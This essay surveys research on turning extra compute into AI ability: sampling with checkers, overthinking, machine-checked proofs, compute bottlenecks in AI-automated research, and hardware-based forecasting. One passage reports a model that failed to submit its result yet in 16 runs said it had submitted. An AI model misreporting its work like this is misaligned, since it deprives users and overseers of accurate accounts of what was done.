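One of the two main ways current language models can use extra inference compute is to write a longer chain of reasoning before the final answer. Each token requires a pass through the network, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 160 trillion operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Each token can draw on the earlier ones, so the model can use an intermediate result or correct a mistake. Many commercial models have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason.

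The other way to use more computation is to have the model make many separate attempts and choose among them. The attempts can differ because the program picks tokens partly at random. An answer can be chosen by a vote, by a model that scores the attempts, or by an outside checker, such as a set of tests for code.

Repeated attempts help only if the model produces a right answer and something then recognises it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures these two steps separately, as *coverage* (the share of problems with at least one right attempt) and *precision* (how reliably one can pick out the right attempts).

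Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts, gives one particular wrong answer on 40%, and gives a different wrong answer each time on the remaining 30%. The chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance that the most common answer is right, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | At least one is right | The vote is right |
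|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 20 | 99.9% | about 30% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

With a reliable checker, 20 attempts are almost always enough to solve the problem. Voting helps slightly at first because it removes the scattered wrong answers, but with more attempts the most common wrong answer wins more often. After 1,000 attempts the vote is almost certain to be wrong, and the many matching answers make the mistake look well supported.

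Both columns use the same model and the same amount of computing. If the model's wrong answers had all been different from one another, the vote would have produced the right answer, even though the model gives it only 30% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) extends this to a general limit. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

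### How much repeated attempts gain

Brown and colleagues gave models repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems reported on the website GitHub. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. Using a weak model several times could also be cheaper. With the same supporting software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems with five attempts per problem, for $10.80 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one attempt per problem, for $39.

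These figures depend on an unusually good checker. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests that define success on SWE-bench Lite, and a programmer with a new bug does not have those tests. Even those tests could give different results for the same program on 11.3% of the problems.

Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker to select an answer on competition mathematics problems, so they tried voting, a separate model that scored each answer, and a combination of the two. They increased the number of attempts by Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 per problem, which took a hundred times the computing. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in the share of correct selected answers under any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

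Bay and Yearick found a similar gap in records of a smaller model, which made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 attempts and added little after that, while coverage reached 88%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came on problems where the wrong answers were scattered.

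Coverage also grows more slowly than a model's average accuracy suggests. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model is right on half its attempts at the easy ones and one in 1,000 attempts at the hard ones. Its average accuracy is about 25%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give a coverage of 94%. The real coverage would be about 50%, because ten attempts solve nearly all the easy problems and hardly any of the hard ones. A model may also be unable to solve some problems with any number of attempts. In Brown's experiments, a family of small models called Pythia solved no programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

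The gap remains in current models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Making five attempts instead of one raises coverage by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Better selection cannot correct every mistake, though. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models that answered the same 150 questions 16 times each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases.

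### Checkers that make mistakes

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. If a model writes a correct program on 30% of attempts, then out of 100 programs, 30 correct and 7 incorrect ones pass, so the first program to pass is correct 81% of the time. More attempts make it almost certain that some program will pass, but that program still has a 19% chance of being wrong. If a weaker model is right on only 3% of attempts, about 10 incorrect programs pass for every 3 correct ones, and the first to pass is correct only 24% of the time.

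*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct. The weaker the model, the more often its programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

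They also calculated how many attempts a model should make if a wrong program does harm. Even with free computing, the best number was often below ten, because problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the model was weak and a mistake did serious harm, the best number could be zero.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that the wrong outputs of stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This can be true without contradicting the previous point, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. If a model is right on 90% of attempts and the tests miss 20% of its mistakes, about 98% of the programs that pass are correct.

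More checking does not necessarily help if the checks share a fault. The same study found that when AI judges miss the same errors, adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. *Verification Trap* (2026) covers programming tasks that contain a false premise, where a model also writes the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. Adding more tests reduced the wrong choices only slightly.

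Buvanesh and colleagues separate random mistakes in checking from systematic ones. They had two fairly small models score their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, and counted how often a wrong solution scored at least as high as a right one. If p is the chance of this for a given pair, they divide it as follows:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The term p² is the systematic part, or *bias*, and p(1 − p) is the *variance*, which measures how much the result changes from one scoring to the next. If a model scores the wrong solution higher 30% of the time and its mistakes are random, averaging many scorings will almost eliminate them. If it scores the wrong solution higher 70% of the time, averaging makes the mistake almost certain, as it did for the vote.

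In the experiments, more computing kept reducing the variance, but the bias soon levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias would eventually account for 91 to 99% of the ranking error. Scoring solutions together in random groups of four raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points over the best earlier method. Even so, the rate at which the chosen solution was right was, on average, 14.3 percentage points lower than the rate at which at least one of the 128 candidates was right.

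### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can make a model miss a question it would otherwise have got right. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in questions that also contained irrelevant probabilities. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning. Its reasoning often included the simple answer but then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

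In one set of tests, the researchers gave the models different reasoning budgets. In another, they let each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. When the questions contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model fell from 70% on its shorter answers to 30% on its longer ones, but it did not show the same fall when the researchers set the budget. The second set of tests is harder to interpret, because a model that is already confused may write more.

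One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Because the wording resembled the well-known birthday problem, some models started an elaborate calculation instead of answering "one". When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led it to give less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

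Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, so they do not show how common such failures are. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractions were pieces of computer code. But longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on tests that were not designed to cause this. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which six open models had to answer at successive points in their reasoning. On average, their accuracy at the end was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below its peak. Stopping at the peak would require knowing where it is, and most of the later steps changed nothing.

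Results for more recent models are mixed. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice that a simulation lacks a physical mechanism, and *CaveBench* (2026) asks six-step questions about physical processes shown in images. The tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) require careful looking, such as counting objects. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

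| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciResearch-Eval* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 93% |
| *CaveBench* | OpenAI's Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| *CaveBench* | Google's Gemini | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| *Active Observers* | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| *Word Sense* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| *Word Sense* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved on the visual tasks, but at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on them even at 31 times the cost. The researchers conclude that the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image, and that further reasoning cannot make up for this. On *CaveBench*, Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums with more computation but fell from 70% to 50% on a test of stress in transparent materials, though each figure comes from only ten examples.

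Claude Opus 5.5 gained a lot from writing more, but another model that writes as much will not necessarily do well. Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, typically wrote about 70,000 tokens per task, almost as many as Opus at maximum effort. Yet when the simulation was wrong, Qwen's estimated range contained the true value in only 38% of cases. Maximum effort also created a new problem for Opus, which in 33 of 198 runs used up its allowed input tokens and then failed to submit its result. In 16 of those runs, it reported that it had submitted the result.

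Longer reasoning helps most when a task needs many steps that the model can carry out reliably. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Even a little reasoning raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, and medium or high effort gave nearly perfect results on chains of up to 1,024 statements. At 2,048, the model using high effort answered 94% of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 65% in an equivalent wording.

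Training can also change whether extra reasoning is useful. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound at first did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, reasoning improved the model's accuracy, which peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

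### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much better checker than most fields. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a computer verifies that every step follows from the ones before it. Stroebl and colleagues treat such proof checkers as an exception to the limit they describe, because a proof that passes is correct. A checker may reject a valid attempt, but the model can try again.

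On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time even when the flow starts smooth. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI released a version checked in Lean.

Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how long the proof took. The agents found it about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, the search took about 880,000 agent-hours, which is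 the upper limit. This total doesn't give the number of arithmetic operations, and OpenAI was also trying other famous problems in the same effort.

A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and these results had needed far less computing. Almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

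The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it had results on roughly 9% of them. If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. At least one result probably took much more. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says that this 199-page proof, which was checked in Lean, did not come from its standard procedure. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models (Binder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

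These proofs are strong evidence that a model can use hours of computing to find a correct answer that nobody knew before. They are weaker evidence that making many attempts until a checker accepts one works. The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof before GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean, so the final Lean check confirmed a long argument that the agents had already got right. The model was also new, and OpenAI launched the effort partly because its internal model had improved so much. An older model might have gained little from the same 88 hours.

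Lean still made the results much easier to trust. It cannot verify whether a formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind, but people can by reading the statement, which is only nine lines long for the zeta function. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. For the rest, mathematicians have to follow the argument, which can run to dozens of pages. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

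## Does more computing power speed up the research itself?

More computing power can also improve AI indirectly, by shortening the experiments that researchers run to find better methods. A team that waits for each result before planning the next test can run 13 tests a year if training a model takes four weeks, and about 90 if it takes four days. This doesn't make the existing recogniser more accurate, but it gives the team more chances to find a better one. Russell credited faster machines with this effect, but still thought that software rather than hardware was holding AI back. If researchers find better software by running experiments, the effects of software and hardware are hard to separate.

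### From weeks to days

*Deep Speech 2* describes how more computing power sped up research at Baidu. Training one of the team's large speech models took more than 10¹⁹ operations, which would take three to six weeks on a single GPU. The team wrote software that trained one model on 8 or 16 GPUs at once, which cut the time to three to five days.

Eight GPUs could instead have trained eight models side by side and produced about as many results in the same period, but the results would all have arrived together after several weeks. A team that gets a result every few days can use each one to plan the next test. A few years earlier, Deng and colleagues had found training so slow that they could not learn which parts of their method mattered.

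Microsoft had a similar experience with CNTK, its software for training neural networks on several GPUs and several computers. In TechRadar's *Machine language*, Microsoft's Xuedong Huang said that the team working on speech recognition for the Cortana assistant had needed weeks to finish one experiment, and that its productivity rose almost tenfold with CNTK. Huang was promoting the software and did not say how he measured productivity. Neither company reported how much faster its error rate fell as a result, and part of the speedup at both companies came from better programming rather than more processors.

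In the blog post *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), an anonymous researcher at a large industrial laboratory said that hardware and data had set almost the whole pace of machine learning. The researcher thought that scientists in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have brought the field to roughly its 2017 state within ten to twenty years. One example was the standard method for training neural networks with several layers, which people knew decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful.

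This is one person's opinion, and the thought experiment supplies data along with the machines, so it cannot separate their effects. Speech recognition is also a partial counterexample. The hardware of 1998 could probably have trained a small network with context-dependent outputs about a decade before researchers showed that one worked. That delay still fits within the researcher's ten to twenty years.

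### Thirty fast copies of every researcher

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which thinking becomes abundant but computing power does not. It reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each of them to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much intellectual labour, but its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate. It would also have enough extra computing power to run the copies.

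Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for processors, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously. Their estimates, converted here into multiples of the normal pace, varied widely:

| Researcher | A past project of their own | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5 to 3× |
| 2 | 2 to 10× | 3.3× |
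| 3 | 8 to 11×, possibly much more | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5 to 10× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10× |

Forethought summarises the overall range as 2 to 20 times, and even 20 times is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. All five still expected some acceleration, because the copies could get more out of the same machines by removing bugs, stopping failing experiments early and choosing more informative ones.

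The researchers also disagreed about how much running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work. One thought it would do so by 5%, and another thought tenfold. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods work only in large models. For example, one researcher said that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with the larger GPT-3 and GPT-4.

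Baidu's speech team would have rejected a useful method if it had tested only a shallow network. The method, *batch normalisation*, rescales the numbers passing between layers. It raised the word error rate from 13.55% to 14.40% in a network with one recurrent layer, a type of layer that carries information along the recording, but lowered it from 10.83% to 9.52% in a network with seven. All the networks had 38 million parameters, so they differed in depth rather than size.

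Five people are a small sample, and Forethought found them through its professional contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The five were also guessing about a situation none of them had experienced.

### Can more researchers make up for too few machines?

Two inputs are *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other. They are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each design one experiment a month, and enough machines to run 120 experiments a month. With ten times as many researchers, it would have 1,000 designs a month but could still run only 120 of them, so its output would rise by 20%. The 900 new researchers would be far more useful if they could work out by analysis what they would otherwise have to test.

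Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. In a common formula, with equal weights for computing power K and labour L:

research effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Below 1, σ means that the inputs are complements, and above 1 that they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes √(K × L), and at 0 the effort equals whichever input is smaller. If K and L both start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort rises as follows:

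| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much computing power per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The estimate of σ is above 1 if a company responds to a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to pay by increasing its computing power per employee by more than 1%. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

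They then measured computing power instead by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs. With this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which the two inputs would be perfect complements.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can give both answers. Suppose pay stays constant, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and a company buys 100 times as much computing power per employee. Quantity has changed far more than price, and σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest training runs have also grown 100-fold. If each experiment is a run of the largest size, it now costs ten times as much as before, yet the company still runs the same number per employee. Measured in experiments, σ is therefore 0.

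The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, the relevant measure is the price of an operation, which is falling. If they need experiments close to full size, progress can become more expensive even as processors get cheaper. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

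The answer affects whether AI systems that do research could keep accelerating their own improvement without more hardware. In this model, they could if σ is above 1 and new ideas do not become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments would hold them back, and progress could keep accelerating only if it would have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

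The data only weakly support either conclusion. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. When they used another method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

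*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls these findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect their estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

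Chan, Winter and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They accept that a self-accelerating process driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might get better at this with more research. Researchers could also move to approaches that need less computing, or find improvements that need no experiments. Relying too heavily on small tests is risky, though, because they can understate an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM.

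### What the laboratories reported in 2026

AI systems now do a substantial part of the research at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision.

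*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, measured by running time, for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' total working time. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

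These figures measure how much labour AI supplies, and they are compatible with any value of σ. A laboratory could give half its work to AI and progress hardly any faster if a shortage of processors held up its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR explains that this need not mean eight times the research if other steps are bottlenecks. If coding had taken half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, one of the other steps was human code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

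OpenAI's report contains more direct evidence about computing power. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of coding agents, reaching a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the agents may not explain the whole increase. The company calls computing power "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

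OpenAI created an unplanned test in August when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the machines, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This is what one would expect if experiments had been waiting for processors, but it does not show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

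The two companies' figures do not show whether progress became faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

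Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cause of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs, and concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

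Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Ruling out training compute does not rule out the computing power used for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

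Doubling labour alone then makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic did expand its experiments in step with its researchers' productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. This argument rests on what the company had reason to do, but METR's finding about training compute does not refute it.

Estimates differ just as widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. Anthropic's estimate implied something like 40 times, which would mean that factors other than labour hold progress back much more. METR's later finding fits the lower figure better, unless much of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments.

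To find out, Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents as the extra researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

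## How far can future abilities be projected from growth in computing power?

If computing power improves both the models and the research behind them, we might be able to forecast AI progress by forecasting computing power. Such a forecast assumes that companies will train models with more computing power, that these models will have a lower loss, that the lower loss will bring new abilities, and that people will find those abilities useful. The evidence is better for the first two assumptions than for the last two.

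### From computing power to usefulness

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives about 4 × 10²¹ operations for training GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before. Whether this growth continues depends on money, chip factories and electricity.

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes a power law that OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by about 11%. By the same rule, 70 times the compute lowers it by about 19%.

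The loss alone, however, is not enough to tell which tasks a model will be able to do. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) reports AI researcher Sara Hooker's argument that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance on later tasks.

METR measures ability more directly with the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The methods are nearly the same within each family, so the models differ mainly in training compute. Ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, so at that rate 70 times the compute would make it about seven times as long. An increase in compute that changes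 loss only a little can therefore still change ability a lot. But the evidence covers only two families, and the researchers estimated many of the horizons from scores on other tests.

Usefulness is harder still to predict. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that the economic impact of models seemed "dramatically behind" their test scores (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug in a program but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He suspected that companies design some of their training with the tests in mind, so that scores rise faster than general ability.

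### Moravec's dates

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to predict from hardware alone when humanlike machines would arrive. He estimated that such a machine would need 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached it in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, though in the book it was the date for the supercomputer.

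*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the estimate tenfold. Moravec started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030.

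In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Anders Sandberg made a rough estimate of the brain's computing power that was 100 times higher than Moravec's. If computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they were doing, even a correction this large would delay the projected date by less than seven years.

A more serious question was whether hardware was holding AI back. Moravec argued that AI had made so little progress from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' programs ran at about a million instructions per second throughout that period. He wrote that speech recognition fitted this pattern. The economist Robin Hanson replied that researchers had long regarded fields such as speech and chess as limited by processing power, and had often chosen other fields they thought were limited by their programs' knowledge. Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress in these other fields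 to keep pace with hardware.

Moravec argued that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. But he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. In a simple model, he replaced 1,000 researchers with ten and spent the savings on supercomputers. With that change, the hardware for human-level AI arrived in year 14 instead of year 20, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then.

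Moravec's 2030 deadline has not passed, but his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second covers only running a trained system. A computer that fast would need more than 6,000 years to repeat GPT-4's training. Moravec did foresee that manufacturers would train systems on much larger computers and copy the results to customers' machines. He suggested computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, but even these would need about six years to repeat the training.

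### What if better methods need less computing?

Yudkowsky objects to such forecasts because the computing power needed for AI depends on how much people know about building it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast computing power will grow, how fast knowledge will grow, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. He compares Moravec's reasoning to predicting that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain does. Brains and computers use electricity very differently, and he argues that they use computation just as differently.

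Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), known as *Bio Anchors*, tried to allow for better methods. AGI is roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do. Cotra made several estimates of the compute needed to train one, based on comparisons such as the size of the brain or all the computation in animals' brains during evolution. She weighted the estimates, then calculated when companies could afford that much compute. The median date was around 2050.

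Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Her main evidence was an image recognition task for which the compute needed had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for AGI.

Yudkowsky argued that this rate did not fit the past, because it implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, without transformers or any technique invented after 2017. Later measurements support his objection. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to LSTMs and transformers. Extended to GPT-2's scale, those curves imply that an LSTM would have needed at least 77 times as much compute as a transformer.

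Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later estimates from Epoch AI. Her figures for spending and chip prices were close, but she had assumed methods would improve by 30% a year, and they improved about threefold. Because of this and smaller errors, *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If AGI required a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

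With the newer figures, a later version of Cotra's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches current expectations, but those are opinions and can't confirm the date. The yearly rate at which methods improve is also very uncertain. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the article, objects that the difficult part was always estimating how much compute AGI requires. Nobody can check that estimate until someone builds AGI, and even then the answer will hold only for the methods its builders used.

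### Two forecasts for speech recognition

Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, asked how much training speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. He used published results for recognisers trained on up to 140 hours of speech. Each time the hours increased tenfold, the word error rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. Moore extended this trend to an error rate of zero, which it would reach at 600,000 to 800,000 hours for one group of results and 3 to 10 million hours for another.

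Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard only about 10,000 hours of speech. For speech recognition systems trained on that much speech, his trend lines still gave error rates of 10 to 20%. He concluded that more data alone would not be enough, and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour of speech.

The exact figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In one set of results, the error rate fell from 20.7% with 33 hours to 18.0% with 123. A straight line and a power law can both pass through these two points:

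| Training speech | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 67 hours (measured: 19.1%) | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 12,000 hours | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 680,000 hours | 0.3% | 7.2% |

The two curves agree at 67 hours, where they can be checked against a measurement, but differ more than twentyfold at 680,000 hours. A straight line must also be wrong eventually, because it ends up predicting negative error rates.

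Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, which is within the lower of Moore's two ranges, but its error rate averaged 12.8% on 13 varied test sets. This does not directly refute Moore, because his forecast was for the methods of 2003 and mostly for easier speech. Google's bell-curve recogniser is a closer test of the forecast. It was trained on far more than 5,870 hours and got 16.0% of words wrong, which is within the range Moore gave for 10,000 hours.

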